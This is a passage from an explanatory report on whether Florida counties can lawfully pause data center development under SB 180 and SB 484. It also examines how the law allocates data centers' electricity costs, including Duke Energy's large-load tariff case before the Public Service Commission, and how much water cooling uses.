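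Commissioners there also want to know who owns the projects, because the applicant behind Project Tango was anonymous. "I think it's important who owns the damn thing," Commissioner Sachs said. Staff agreed to look into a disclosure rule but warned that it might conflict with state law, which lets developers keep their identities confidential for up to a year.

Hernando County's planners expect to bring commissioners any needed changes to the comprehensive plan or land development regulations before the one-year moratorium ends. Some residents wanted a complete ban, but the county attorney, Jon Jouben, told commissioners that they could not simply prohibit data centers and would have to regulate them through planning and zoning. DeeVon Quirolo of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, hoped the county would keep out the largest data centers but allow small ones that run on solar power and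 recirculate their cooling water.

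## Can a Florida county lawfully pause data centers?

Florida counties can ordinarily pause a kind of development while they write rules for it. Whether they can pause data centers before October 2027 is unsettled, because two recent state laws seem to conflict. SB 180, a 2025 hurricane recovery law, stops local governments from tightening their planning rules until October 2027. SB 484, the 2026 data center law, preserves their planning authority over electricity customers of 50 MW or more. County officials have disagreed about how the two laws interact, and no court or state agency appears to have ruled on it.

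The ordinary legal test for a moratorium is easy to meet. The moratorium must aim to preserve the status quo and be rationally connected to the local government's effort to change its development rules. A draft data center ordinance from Madison County, on the Georgia border, includes this test and cites *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs*, a 2004 state appeals court decision (*Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda*, 2026). A one-year pause with a study, like Pasco's, should pass, but a county that kept renewing its pause without working on any rules would have a harder time.

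### What SB 180 prohibits

Legislators presented SB 180 as a way to speed up recovery from the 2024 hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton. The relevant part, section 28 (Laws of Florida, *Ch. 2025-190*, 2025), applies to every county in the federal disaster declarations for those storms, and to the cities inside them. The declarations covered every county in Florida, as Busch (2026) notes in *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida*. Busch works for 1000 Friends of Florida, a planning group that is suing over the law.

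Until October 1, 2027, these local governments may not propose or adopt:

- a moratorium on "construction, reconstruction, or redevelopment of any property damaged by such hurricanes";
- "more restrictive or burdensome amendments" to their comprehensive plans or land development regulations;
- "more restrictive or burdensome procedures" for reviewing or approving site plans, development permits or development orders.

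Any measure that breaks these rules is void from the start, and the rules apply retroactively to August 1, 2024. Section 28 does not define "restrictive or burdensome". According to the Miami Herald, early drafts contained the phrase, legislators removed or weakened it, and Representative Fiona McFarland restored a broader version near the end of the session.

The ban on moratoriums covers only land that the storms damaged, so a pause on building data centers on undamaged pasture falls outside it. A county can argue that the Legislature left other moratoriums alone, because it would not have needed to mention moratoriums if the wider bans on "burdensome" rules already covered them all. Another part of SB 180 suggests that legislators chose the damaged-land limit deliberately. For a year after a hurricane, it bars moratoriums in disaster-declared counties within 100 miles of the storm's track,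 and the summary in Mondaq's *SB 180 in Florida Protecting Property Rights After Hurricanes* does not limit that bar to damaged property.

A serious weakness in the argument is that a pause can also be an amendment or a procedure. Palm Beach County staff drafted theirs as a revision to the land development code, and refusing to accept an application is about as burdensome a review procedure as a county could adopt. The draft exempts property damaged by the three hurricanes, which satisfies the ban on moratoriums but not the bans on burdensome amendments and procedures.

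Whether a pause is "more restrictive" also depends on what the rules allowed before. Officials in Pasco and Alachua counties say their codes never permitted large data centers. If they are right, a pause on building permits doesn't restrict landowners any further, but a pause on rezoning requests still does.

Pinellas County, which contains St. Petersburg, took this idea furthest. Its commissioners asked staff for a resolution stating that the existing code does not allow large-scale AI data centers, according to Business Observer's *Pinellas County closes the door on large-scale data centers*. Such a resolution would describe the current rules without tightening them, so it is probably safer under SB 180 than a moratorium. But a developer could still ask the county to change the rules.

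A county can also refuse that request. A refusal leaves the rules unchanged, so section 28 should not apply. The section lets a county enforce a rule change or permit that a private owner sought for its own land, even if the terms are strict. Counties therefore have some room to deal with data centers one application at a time.

### Who can enforce it

Anyone who lives or owns a business in a county can sue over a violation of section 28, even if they own no land and have no plans for a data center. A developer from elsewhere with only a contract to buy a site might not qualify, but could presumably find a resident or business owner who does.

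A plaintiff who files a complaint showing a violation is entitled to a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the measure while the case continues. A county could therefore lose its pause unusually quickly, in the first weeks of a lawsuit. A plaintiff who wins also recovers reasonable attorney fees and costs.

Counties can limit that expense. If a resident or business owner sends written notice of a violation, the county has 14 days to announce that it intends to repeal the measure and another 14 to repeal it. If it meets both deadlines, it owes no fees or damages. This makes it fairly cheap for a county to adopt a pause and see whether anyone objects, which may be one reason so many did. But section 28 does not clearly require a plaintiff to send the notice before suing.

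The state has also enforced the law. Busch reported that the Department of Commerce had sent letters to local governments across Florida declaring their comprehensive plan amendments void. FlaglerLive reported that Ocoee, a city in Orange County, challenged one such decision and an administrative law judge ruled against the city. Counties that finish their data center studies may want to amend their comprehensive plans, and those amendments would go to the same department.

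### Attempts to overturn or repair SB 180

Twenty-five cities and counties sued over SB 180 in fall 2025. A week later, 1000 Friends of Florida and an Orange County resident filed their own constitutional challenge, according to WFSU (2025). In December, a Leon County judge refused to block the law but let a challenge go ahead, as WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025) reports.

On March 31, 2026, Judge Angela Dempsey dismissed most of the main complaint but let a few constitutional and statutory claims proceed, according to Hoodline's AI-assisted article *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026). The outcome of those claims is unclear, but local officials still treated the law as binding in August.

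The Legislature came close to fixing the problem. Senator Nick DiCeglie, a Pinellas Republican who had sponsored SB 180, filed SB 840 for the 2026 session. By Busch's account, it would have ended the statewide freeze in July 2026 and limited future freezes to matters of hurricane rebuilding. It would also have protected local floodplain standards, cut the radius around future storms from 100 miles to 50, and removed provisions on suing local governments for injunctions.

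The Senate passed SB 840 unanimously, but the House never gave it a hearing, and it died in a subcommittee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 840* (2026). The Senate gave SB 484 its final vote the same day. If both bills had become law, they would have removed the main legal doubt about the data center pauses before Pasco adopted its own.

### Did SB 484 give counties back their power?

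SB 484 created section 163.326 of the Florida Statutes. In it, the Legislature finds that data centers and other large electricity users may present unusual planning problems, and states that it intends local governments to address them through their plans and land-use rules. The operative sentence provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" to use the planning powers "granted by law with respect to large load customers".

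Palm Beach County's staff, whose project was managed by an assistant county attorney, concluded that neither the moratorium nor the permanent rules that follow it would conflict with SB 180. In their August report, they reasoned that SB 484 came after SB 180 and puts no limits on a county's authority over large load customers.

The argument draws on two familiar rules for reading statutes. When two laws conflict, courts tend to favor the later one and the more specific one. SB 484 is almost a year newer than SB 180 and narrower, since SB 180 covers development of every kind.

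The timing of section 163.326 also helps Palm Beach. The Florida Legislature made it effective immediately, before most of the act. If counties could not tighten any rule until October 2027, then for the section's first 17 months they would be required to address a problem with little power to change the relevant rules.

Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, got the opposite advice. Commissioner Donna Cameron Cepeda wanted a five-year moratorium, but the county attorney's office told her that SB 180 did not allow one, according to *Hillsborough County to draft large-scale data center ban* (Alspach, 2026). She asked instead for a measure to be ready in October 2027. Llovio reported that it could take effect sooner if the courts struck down SB 180. When a reporter asked how the law prevented a moratorium in Hillsborough, a county spokesperson referred the question to the Legislature. Other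 counties had already passed moratoriums under the same law.

The wording of section 163.326 strongly supports Hillsborough's position. To "maintain" authority means to keep the authority one already has, and by May 2026 SB 180 had already cut back local governments' planning powers. Because SB 180 is a law, the powers "granted by law" arguably include its limits. The Legislature could have begun the sentence with "notwithstanding" SB 180, the usual way to create an exception. It used that word in section 28 to exempt changes that private owners request. Courts are also reluctant to find that a new law has implicitly repealed part of an old one when they can give effect to both.

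The legislative record gives Palm Beach little support. Neither the Florida Senate staff's February analysis of SB 484 nor the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the companion bill mentions SB 180. House staff wrote only that the bill "clarifies" that local governments "retain authority". The failure of SB 840 in the same session suggests that the House did not want to loosen SB 180 generally. However, bills can fail for many reasons, and judges give such failures limited weight.

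Section 163.326 makes clear that SB 484's new state rules on electricity and water do not replace local zoning. FSU College of Law's *Local Governments Still Matter* reads it this way, and adds that local controls remain "subject to state and local law". The section therefore has a purpose even if it changed nothing, which weakens any argument by Palm Beach that it would otherwise be pointless.

The section also prevents a large load customer from counting as an electric substation. Florida law lets utilities build substations in most land-use categories, and a local government must approve one that meets its standards. Without this provision, the developer of a data center with its own substation might have tried to use the faster approval process for substations.

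Hillsborough's reading is somewhat stronger on the text alone. Palm Beach's reading better fits DeSantis's December 2025 proposal to let local governments prohibit data centers. A judge who saw a real conflict between the two laws could adopt Palm Beach's reading.

Shortly before DeSantis signed SB 484, Pinellas County Commissioner Kathleen Peters wanted to ban data centers, but SB 180 appeared to make that impossible, according to Styza's *Peters seeks to block data centers despite state law*. FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers* reported that, after the signing, Pinellas leaders were waiting for legal opinions on whether the new law overrode parts of SB 180. Those opinions do not appear to be public. The commissioners later chose a resolution, which avoided the need for a new restriction.

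Nassau County invited a lawyer from Nabors, Giblin & Nickerson, a firm that specializes in local government, to speak about the two laws. In July, a regional planning official emailed Putnam County the recording (Nolen, 2026, *Data Center Discussion SB-484 & SB-180*).

General summaries of SB 484 do not establish whether local governments can adopt stricter rules before October 2027. The Florida Association of Counties' *SB 484* (2026) says that an earlier version of the bill "explicitly affirms" counties' planning authority, and Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484* says that local governments "retain significant authority".

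### Pauses that reach below 50 MW

Even if Palm Beach's reading is right, it protects only part of some counties' restrictions. Section 163.326 preserves authority only over large load customers, so SB 180 would still apply in full to data centers below 50 MW.

Palm Beach's staff avoided the problem by copying the state's definition into their moratorium. The other places that chose a 50 MW threshold, such as Leon County and Lakeland, also avoid it.

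Pasco's pause is more open to legal challenge because it covers projects as small as 2.5 MW. The 19.9 MW project at Double Branch is well below the size threshold in section 163.326, so Pasco could not rely on that section to block it. The county would have to argue that SB 180 bars moratoriums only on storm-damaged land, or that its code never allowed data centers. Bay County's pause, with its 5 MW threshold, has the same problem, as do the pauses with no minimum size, such as Citrus County's.

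A developer proposing a 20 MW data center may have a better case against a county than one proposing a 600 MW campus, even though most residents are worried about the campus.

Pasco could cite the finding at the start of section 163.326, which refers to "data centers and other large load customers" and, read generously, treats all data centers as a planning concern. But the word "other" suggests that legislators meant data centers that are large load customers, and the sentence that preserves local authority mentions only those customers. Findings also don't usually create powers, though they can help a judge interpret them.

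This analysis rests on the text because no court appears to have tested it. A judge who agreed might strike down a pause only as it applies to data centers under 50 MW and leave the rest in force, if the ordinance allowed that.

Most one-year pauses from mid-2026 will end before SB 180's freeze does in October 2027, so permanent rules that replace them on time will face the same objection. Leon's 18-month pause should outlast the freeze, so the county could adopt its rules afterward. Counties with shorter pauses could extend them, though the extensions could also be challenged. They could also write rules that allow some data centers where the old code allowed none, and argue that the change makes the code less restrictive. A new hurricane could disrupt these plans by starting another one-year freeze in nearby counties.

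### What a pause can cost a landowner

Landowners may also have rights that limit a moratorium, and these depend much more on the particular project than SB 180's limits do.

An owner may have a vested right to finish a project under the rules in force when the government approved it or construction began. Florida courts protect an owner who relied in good faith on something the government did or failed to do, and then spent so much or took on such large obligations that changing the rules would be highly unfair. The Florida Supreme Court applied this test in *Hollywood Beach Hotel v. City of Hollywood* (1976). An owner who has a building permit and has poured the foundations has a strong claim, but buying land because the zoning looked favorable usually isn't enough for one.

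David Miltenberger, the developer at Double Branch, would probably struggle to meet this test, since he had no permit and Pasco denies that the zoning allowed his project. Companies with complete applications are in a better position, though an application alone rarely creates a vested right. There should be fewer disputes because Palm Beach decided to keep processing complete applications and Citrus and DeSoto exempted pending rezonings.

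Pasco's decision to backdate its moratorium to the first public notice has some support in Florida case law. Under the "zoning in progress" doctrine, courts have let a local government refuse a permit when it was already working on a rule that would prohibit the project.

Owners can also claim that a pause amounts to a taking, for which the U.S. Constitution requires compensation. The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a plan. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban on all use of land does not automatically require compensation. Courts must instead weigh the owner's financial loss and reasonable expectations, along with the nature of the government's action.

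A data center pause is much milder than the Tahoe moratoriums. The owner of a pasture can still farm it, sell it or build whatever else the zoning allows. The loss is mostly the premium a data center developer would pay over other buyers, and a pause may only delay that sale. A federal takings claim against a 12-month pause would therefore be hard to win. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority suggested that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special skepticism, but it declined to set a fixed limit.

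### Is the Harris Act why most pauses last a year?

Florida law gives property owners more protection than the U.S. Constitution does. The Bert J. Harris, Jr., Private Property Rights Protection Act, passed in 1995, requires compensation when a government action places an "inordinate burden" on an existing use of land or a vested right, even if the action is not a taking. A future use can count as an "existing use" if it is reasonably foreseeable, not speculative, suitable for the land and compatible with neighboring uses, and if it has already raised the land's market value.

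The act generally excludes temporary effects, but since 2011 a temporary restriction on development that lasts longer than one year may count as an inordinate burden, depending on the circumstances. A county therefore has a strong defense only if its pause lasts no more than 12 months.

This probably helps explain why 12 months is so common, though no county appears to have publicly given it as the reason. Pasco's county attorney told commissioners that their pause could last only a year at first, which is consistent with the Harris Act. Lake County's extension through June 2027 also keeps its total pause close to a year from its first vote in June 2026. But counties may also have chosen 12 months because of the Supreme Court's remark about one-year moratoriums, or by copying each other's ordinances, as they often do.

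A pause can legally last longer than one year. Leon County's 18-month pause will pass the one-year mark in October 2027 and remain valid under the Harris Act, because the act lets owners seek compensation but does not void the restriction. An owner would still have to show that the pause burdened a particular property. The owner would need an appraisal of the loss and would have to present the claim to the county at least 90 days before suing. The county would have to make a settlement offer. If the case went to court, a judge would decide whether the burden was inordinate and a jury would set the compensation.

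Leon's risk therefore depends on whether anyone owns land there with a realistic prospect of a large data center. North Port's proposed 18-month pause would carry more risk because a company already has an application pending there. Ormond Beach plans to replace its 18-month pause with a permanent ban, which the exclusion for temporary effects would not protect.

If Pasco's 12 months run from the July vote, its pause will cover more than 13 months, counting from the backdated start. An owner might argue that this exceeds the one-year mark, but the extra weeks would matter only if the pause had affected the owner's property during that time.

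### How developers' lawsuits have turned out

Developers elsewhere have started to sue over moratoriums. Hill County, in rural North Texas, approved a data center moratorium of up to a year, apparently the first by a Texas county. A developer then sued for $100 million in damages, and the county repealed the measure two weeks after adopting it, according to FlaglerLive's *Texas County Rescinds Its Data Center Moratorium After $100 Million Lawsuit* (2026).

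Because Hill County gave up, the case is little help in judging whether a moratorium is lawful. It is also a poor guide to Florida law, since Texas counties generally have no zoning power and Florida counties do. It does show how much pressure a large claim can put on a small government. Several of the Florida counties with pauses, including Holmes and Jackson, are also rural.

A Tennessee local government fared better in federal court, where a judge dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, in part because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer may try again. The ruling addressed how the developer had framed its case and did not establish that data center moratoriums are constitutional.

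Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes other developers' arguments in federal court that local moratoriums expressly target them and violate their right to due process. In Florida, the accusation of targeting would fit Lakeland, which was reacting to Project Swan, better than Hernando County, which had no proposal before it. Even so, a local government can respond to a particular project if it has a rational planning reason for the general rule it adopts.

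No Florida court appears to have decided a challenge to a data center pause. The first such case may be quite different from the one in Tennessee, because any county resident can sue under SB 180 without proving a property interest.

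## Will other customers pay for the electricity that data centers need?

A county can block a data center, but it can't control what a utility charges other customers if a company builds one. SB 484 makes the Public Service Commission (PSC) responsible for that issue and requires investor-owned utilities to charge their largest customers the full cost of serving them. This reduces the risk to other customers but doesn't remove it, because the PSC still has to decide how to measure "full cost" and about a quarter of Floridians buy power from utilities the law doesn't cover.

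### How one customer can change everyone's bill

An investor-owned utility charges its customers for what it spends on power plants and lines, plus a profit. It collects most of this money through base rates, which the PSC sets after reviewing the utility's costs and dividing them among classes of customers, such as households and factories. The utility charges separately for fuel, at cost. A very large new customer can affect both base rates and fuel charges.

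A data center of several hundred megawatts may need a power plant that the utility would not otherwise build. If new plants cost more than old ones and the data center pays the same average price as other businesses, the utility's other customers cover part of the difference.

Companies can also close a data center or move its servers long before the utility has paid off the power plant built to serve it. Some never open the data center, or use less power than they promised. Mark McNees of Florida State University, whose research covers who pays for large infrastructure, points out in a letter to the PSC (*Public Comment*, 2026) that under ordinary rules, other customers pay the remaining cost unless someone has agreed in advance to pay it.

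Other customers can pay more for fuel even if the data center pays for every plant and line it needs. Utilities generally run their cheapest plants first, so extra demand means running more expensive ones. As an invented example, suppose a utility sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year at an average fuel cost of $30 per megawatt-hour. A data center adds 600,000 megawatt-hours, roughly what a 100 MW site uses at two-thirds of capacity, and fuel for that extra power costs $50 per megawatt-hour. The average rises to about $31.13, so a household that uses one megawatt-hour a month pays about $1.13 more each month.

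A large customer can also lower other people's bills. Lines and power plants cost about the same whether they are busy or idle, so selling more electricity spreads those costs over more sales. If the data center in the example paid $10 per megawatt-hour more than the utility spends to serve it, other customers would have $6 million a year less to cover. Data centers run day and night, so they use plants that would otherwise be idle overnight. The benefit depends on the utility having spare capacity, and it can disappear once the utility has to build more.

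### What has happened to prices elsewhere

In research from 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. Average prices tended to rise less where demand grew more, which is consistent with new customers helping to pay for existing equipment. The researchers cautioned that this might not continue if growth required expensive new supply. They also studied growth in demand of every kind, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of data centers.

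PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. In 2025 its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction, in which PJM pays power plants to be available for a year. Utilities across the region share that cost, including those with no data center nearby.

Florida has no auction like PJM's. Its large utilities own most of their plants, and the PSC sets their rates based on their costs, so a sudden price jump like PJM's is less likely. The cost of new plants would reach Florida customers more slowly, through rate cases.

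Duke Energy Florida told the PSC that residential rates had not spiked in parts of Virginia and Georgia with huge new data centers, according to E&E News' *Duke points to Virginia, Georgia to defend proposed data center rates*. Duke was arguing for its own tariff, and a comparison of local rates can miss costs that are shared across a region or have not yet reached bills. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that a data center always raises its neighbors' electricity prices.

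At least one federal regulator doubts that customers have enough protection. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved transmission terms for large customers of Duke's sister company in the Carolinas. Commissioner David Rosner called the new protections "meaningful, if imperfect" but said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

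### What section 366.043 requires

SB 484's electricity rules, in section 366.043 of the Florida Statutes (Florida Legislature, *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities*, 2026), apply only to customers with loads of 50 MW or more. A customer cannot avoid them by splitting one site's load among several smaller connections, but a company with two 40 MW data centers in different places would pay ordinary business rates at both. The 19.9 MW project that Pasco County blocked at Double Branch would also pay ordinary rates if the county ever allowed it.

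The utility's tariff must "reasonably ensure" that each customer above the threshold pays its own full cost of service. That includes the costs of connection, operations and maintenance, "incremental" transmission and generation (the lines and plants that the utility adds to serve that customer), and anything else required to serve the customer.

The next sentence is stricter because it omits the word "reasonably" and bars utilities from leaving their other customers with the risk that a large customer will not pay. A utility therefore has a weak legal case for a tariff that exposes households to a data center's bankruptcy, although the PSC still has to judge how much protection is enough.

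The law names seven kinds of financial tools that the PSC may approve:

- payments toward construction, which the utility can return over time
- demand charges, based on the customer's peak use, with a minimum if the PSC wants one
- charges for new generation
- financial guarantees
- minimum load factors, which set how steadily the customer must use its capacity
- take-or-pay terms, which make the customer pay for the capacity it reserved whether or not it uses it
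- minimum contract periods, with fees for leaving early

The House made all of these optional, a change that Duke has cited in defending its tariff. But a utility that used none of them would struggle to explain how it had protected other customers from the risk of nonpayment.

Under Section 366.043, tariffs and contracts must also leave utilities free to cut power to large customers, such as data centers, to keep the grid stable, limit an outage or protect the public. The section does not require utilities to cut off data centers before homes.

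### If the customer leaves after five years

An example with invented numbers shows why the contract terms matter. A utility builds a plant and lines for a 100 MW data center, at a fixed cost of $20 million a year for 20 years, including financing. The data center pays the full amount for five years, then closes. The remaining 15 years cost $300 million, and no other customer needs the plant.

| Contract terms | Data center pays after closing | Cost left over |
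|---|---|---|
| No take-or-pay and no exit fee | $0 | $300 million |
| Take-or-pay at 80% for all 20 years | $240 million | $60 million |
| Take-or-pay at 80%, but the customer can leave for three years of minimum payments | $48 million | $252 million |
| The same exit fee, but the company is bankrupt and had secured only 10% of it | $4.8 million | $295.2 million |

The PSC decides how much of the remaining cost other customers pay and how much the utility's shareholders pay. If a million other customers split all of that cost equally over the 15 years, each would pay $20 a year in the first case and $4 in the second.

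The exit fee makes a large difference. A 20-year take-or-pay contract protects other customers for 20 years only if leaving early costs about as much as staying. In the third case, the customer can leave by paying a fifth of what it would otherwise owe, so other customers are not much better off than with no contract.

The example could overstate the leftover cost because it assumes that the plant has no other use. In a growing state, new demand might take up half of the plant's output, which would reduce the leftover cost in the first case to $150 million. The example could also understate what other customers would pay, because it assumes that the data center paid the full cost of serving it while it was open.

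### Did the law "ensure" that rates would not rise?

On July 22, 2026, two days before he came out against a statewide moratorium, Donalds wrote on X that SB 484 "ensures that utility rates will not go up due to data centers." He was replying to David Jolly, the leading Democrat in the race, who had accused him of dismissing the consequences of data centers. Donalds added that he had introduced a similar bill in Congress.

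PolitiFact rated the claim Half True on August 7. McNees, one of the experts it consulted, told Putterman that the law "directs a process, not a result". The law requires the PSC to approve certain kinds of tariffs but does not cap rates or ban increases. PolitiFact also noted that utilities do not have to use the financial tools in the law.

Gates McGavick, the campaign's communications director, replied that "no electric rate change" takes effect without the PSC's approval and that the commission must ensure data centers pay their own costs. He added that the campaign expected city-owned utilities and cooperatives "to follow suit".

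The first part of that reply is true, but the claim still fails because the PSC can approve increases. In November 2025 it approved a four-year settlement for Florida Power & Light (FPL) under which rates rise every year after 2026. The average monthly bill for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours should reach $148.15 in 2029, according to NewsRadio 92.3's *Florida PSC Approves Four-Year FPL Rate Plan*. Commission approval therefore does not guarantee stable rates, though the settlement does not show that data centers caused the increases.

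What the campaign described isn't guaranteed for customers of city-owned utilities and cooperatives, whose local boards can copy the state's rules, write stronger ones or do nothing. In a county like Pasco, where some suppliers must follow the state's rules and others can choose, two data centers of the same size could have very different contracts, with different risks for their neighbors.

The other gap PolitiFact identified is fuel. Utilities pass higher fuel costs on to customers, and SB 484 does not cap those charges, even if a data center's demand pushes them up. The law's list of costs is open-ended, so the PSC might be able to count the extra fuel a data center requires as part of its cost of service and charge the data center for it. But the law does not mention fuel, and the calculation would be difficult because a utility would have to estimate which plants it would have run without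 that customer.

Half True is a fair rating. Donalds was right about what the law is for, and wrong to promise that it would work.

### What FPL agreed to before the law

FPL, the state's largest utility, already had special terms for large customers when SB 484 passed. McNees traces how those protections weakened during negotiations in the rate case that ended with the November 2025 settlement.

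In February 2025, FPL proposed that a large customer pay demand charges on at least 90 percent of its contracted capacity, or on its highest recent use if that was greater. FPL later lowered the minimum to 70 percent. A group representing data center developers had wanted 65 percent, while a witness for the Office of Public Counsel, which represents utility customers before the PSC, proposed 80 percent as a compromise. The final settlement kept 70 percent.

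The 70 percent figure is probably less of a problem for other customers than it sounds, because it applies only to demand charges, which recover part of the fixed cost of lines and customer service. FPL's large customers must also pay the full charge for new generation, however much power they use. The developers' group argued that over a 20-year contract this gave other customers strong protection. New plants are the main worry with very large data centers, so the generation charge may matter more than the disputed percentage.

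Duke filed months before SB 484's October 1 deadline, so its case became the first test of the law. It is unclear what FPL, Tampa Electric and Florida Public Utilities filed, or whether FPL kept its 2025 terms.

### What Duke proposed

Duke first asked for a large-customer tariff with its own rates in September 2025. After the Legislature passed SB 484, Duke withdrew that request and filed a new one on April 22, 2026. The new version lowered the threshold from 100 MW to 50 MW and lengthened the minimum contract from 15 years to 20. It also dropped the special rates, so large data centers would pay the same rates as Duke's existing business customers until January 1, 2028.

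The other terms appear in the Florida Public Service Commission's *Prehearing Order* (2026), which sets out each side's position:

- The customer pays the estimated cost of extending service to its site in advance, and Duke can refund some of it later.
- Its minimum bill is based on 75 to 85 percent of the capacity in its contract.
- It must give two years' notice before leaving early.
- If it leaves before service starts, it pays everything Duke has spent so far.
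- If it leaves later, it pays three years of minimum bills plus the remaining value of the connection equipment, less any refund that Duke still owes it.
- It must back its obligations with cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee from its parent company.

The Office of Public Counsel asked the PSC to reject Duke's proposal. Walt Trierweiler, who leads the office, said at the August hearing that the proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law (DiGangi, 2026, *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers*). His office mainly objected that Duke had reused rates from a 2024 settlement, negotiated before SB 484 was filed. Duke also conceded that the advance payment does not cover new generation, one of the costs the law names.

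Florida Rising, an advocacy group, argued that existing business rates already recover less than the cost of serving the customers on them, and that putting a data center on those rates would increase the subsidy that households and small businesses already provide. The group also calculated that the security requirement guaranteed only 10 percent of the exit payment. If that is right, the last row of the table above approximates what would happen if a data center company failed.

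McNees objected that the interim rates charge each customer an average share of the whole system's cost, while the law requires a large customer to pay for the capacity added to serve it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that existing capacity costs $100 per kilowatt a year and new capacity costs $200. A 100 MW customer paying the average rate would contribute $10 million a year toward a plant that costs $20 million a year. Other customers could owe the remaining $10 million a year even if the data center stayed for all 20 years and paid every bill on time.

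Duke's rate expert, Steven Wishart, answered that federal regulators had once considered charging each customer for the grid upgrades that would not have happened "but for" its request, but declined to make that the general rule for utilities like Duke. The regulators thought that deciding which upgrades a particular customer had caused was too subjective, and that upgrades benefited the whole network.

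McNees accepted this for shared transmission lines but not for power plants. A 20-year contract for a stated amount of capacity makes it much clearer why a utility needs a new plant, and Florida's law names incremental generation. McNees has the better reading of the statute. Calculating the right charge will still be hard when Duke builds one plant to serve both a data center and ordinary growth.

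### Who is at risk before 2028?

Duke's strongest defense is that other customers face little risk in the short term. The 2024 settlement freezes its base rates through the end of 2027. Duke said that if a data center arrived before then and did not cover the cost of serving it, shareholders would absorb the loss. *Florida regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects residents* (Meszaros, 2026) also describes this commitment. Duke had not signed any very large customers, and its planners estimated that a gas plant to serve one would take six to eight years to site and build.

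McNees agreed that households did not face an imminent cost shift. The Office of Public Counsel was less reassured, because the freeze does not control how the PSC divides costs among customers when it sets the next rates. Duke might spend money on a data center in 2027 and ask to recover part of it from all customers in 2028. Duke said it would include such costs in a future rate case only if it properly showed who should pay.

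The freeze covers base rates but not every charge on a bill. In November 2026 the PSC approved reductions that will save Duke's residential customers up to $33 a month from January, according to WFTV's *Duke Energy bills set to drop in 2027* (2026). These savings presumably come from the charges that are not frozen. Duke is not serving any of the new large data centers, so the savings are not evidence that data centers lower bills.

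Some of Duke's existing industrial customers supported its plan. Nucor, which makes steel, and PCS Phosphate, which makes fertilizer ingredients, told the PSC that the proposal complied with SB 484. Large customers that Duke already served at the end of 2025 would be exempt from the new contract terms, so these companies had good reason to want a tariff aimed at new customers. The Florida Industrial Power Users Group asked the PSC to ensure that existing large customers did not subsidize data centers.

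### What the PSC has decided

The PSC suspended Duke's tariff on June 2 to give its staff time to study it, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Vote Sheet* (2026). In July it refused a request from the Office of Public Counsel and Florida Rising to dismiss the case, finding that a hearing was needed to settle factual questions. Neither decision established whether the tariff complied with SB 484.

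The hearing took place on August 25. On October 22, the staff gave the commissioners three options in *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026): approve the tariff as filed, reject it, or reject it and let Duke file a modified version. The staff also recommended changes to three parts of the tariff.

Duke's definition of a large customer counted only "firm" load, meaning power that Duke has not reserved the right to interrupt. A 200 MW data center that agreed to occasional interruptions might therefore have avoided the new terms. SB 484 does not distinguish between firm and interruptible load.

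The second change concerned Duke's freedom to negotiate. The tariff would have let Duke change "non-material" terms for individual customers without the PSC's approval. Duke listed terms it considered material, including the length of the contract, the minimum bill and the exit payment, but it would have decided for itself whether any other term was material. The Office of Public Counsel objected that the PSC could not enforce a tariff without knowing what the utility had promised each customer. The third change concerned the security that customers must provide.

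The commissioners were due to vote on November 3, but the result is unclear. The staff's memo also listed December 22, eight months after Duke filed, as the date by which the tariff could take effect.

Whatever the commissioners chose, their more important decision will be on permanent rates for large customers. Duke has promised to propose those rates by the end of March 2027, to take effect on January 1, 2028. McNees urged the PSC to state beforehand that the permanent rates must charge a data center for the new generation it requires. He warned that otherwise, later negotiations could reduce the percentages that protect other customers.

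## What else would a large data center cost its neighbors and bring to the community?

Higher electricity bills would affect customers across a utility's territory, while a data center's water use, noise and exhaust mainly affect the people living near it. The main benefit is property tax paid to their county, because a large data center employs few people once it is running. Nearly every figure for the harms and benefits of Florida's proposed data centers is a forecast, and several come from developers who had not chosen a cooling design.

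### How much water does cooling use?

Servers turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Evaporative cooling removes this heat by evaporating water from a cooling tower, so the operator has to keep replacing the water. The operator also has to drain some of the remaining water because minerals build up in it.

A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid between the servers and equipment that releases their heat. If fans cool that equipment, the system needs very little water after the first fill, but it uses more electricity and can be louder. Some closed loops instead pass their heat to a cooling tower, which still evaporates water. The county therefore can't determine how much water a site will need from a developer's promise of a closed loop alone.

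Evaporating a gallon of water removes a little over 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that drew one megawatt around the clock and relied entirely on evaporation for cooling would lose about 9,400 gallons a day. Most data centers use less water per megawatt. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that U.S. data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023 while using 176 million megawatt-hours of electricity, or about 2,300 gallons a day for each megawatt drawn. The water estimate comes from a model of the industry, not from water meters.

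The table compares these rates with figures from Florida proposals, per megawatt of capacity. The first two rows assume a data center runs at two-thirds of capacity.

| Basis | Gallons a day per MW |
|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | 6,300 |
| U.S. average in 2023 | 1,500 |
| Double Branch, developer's first estimate | 1,400 |
| DeSoto County project, top of developer's range | 750 |
| Project Tango, limit of the county's pipeline | 170 |
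| Double Branch, revised estimate | 28 |

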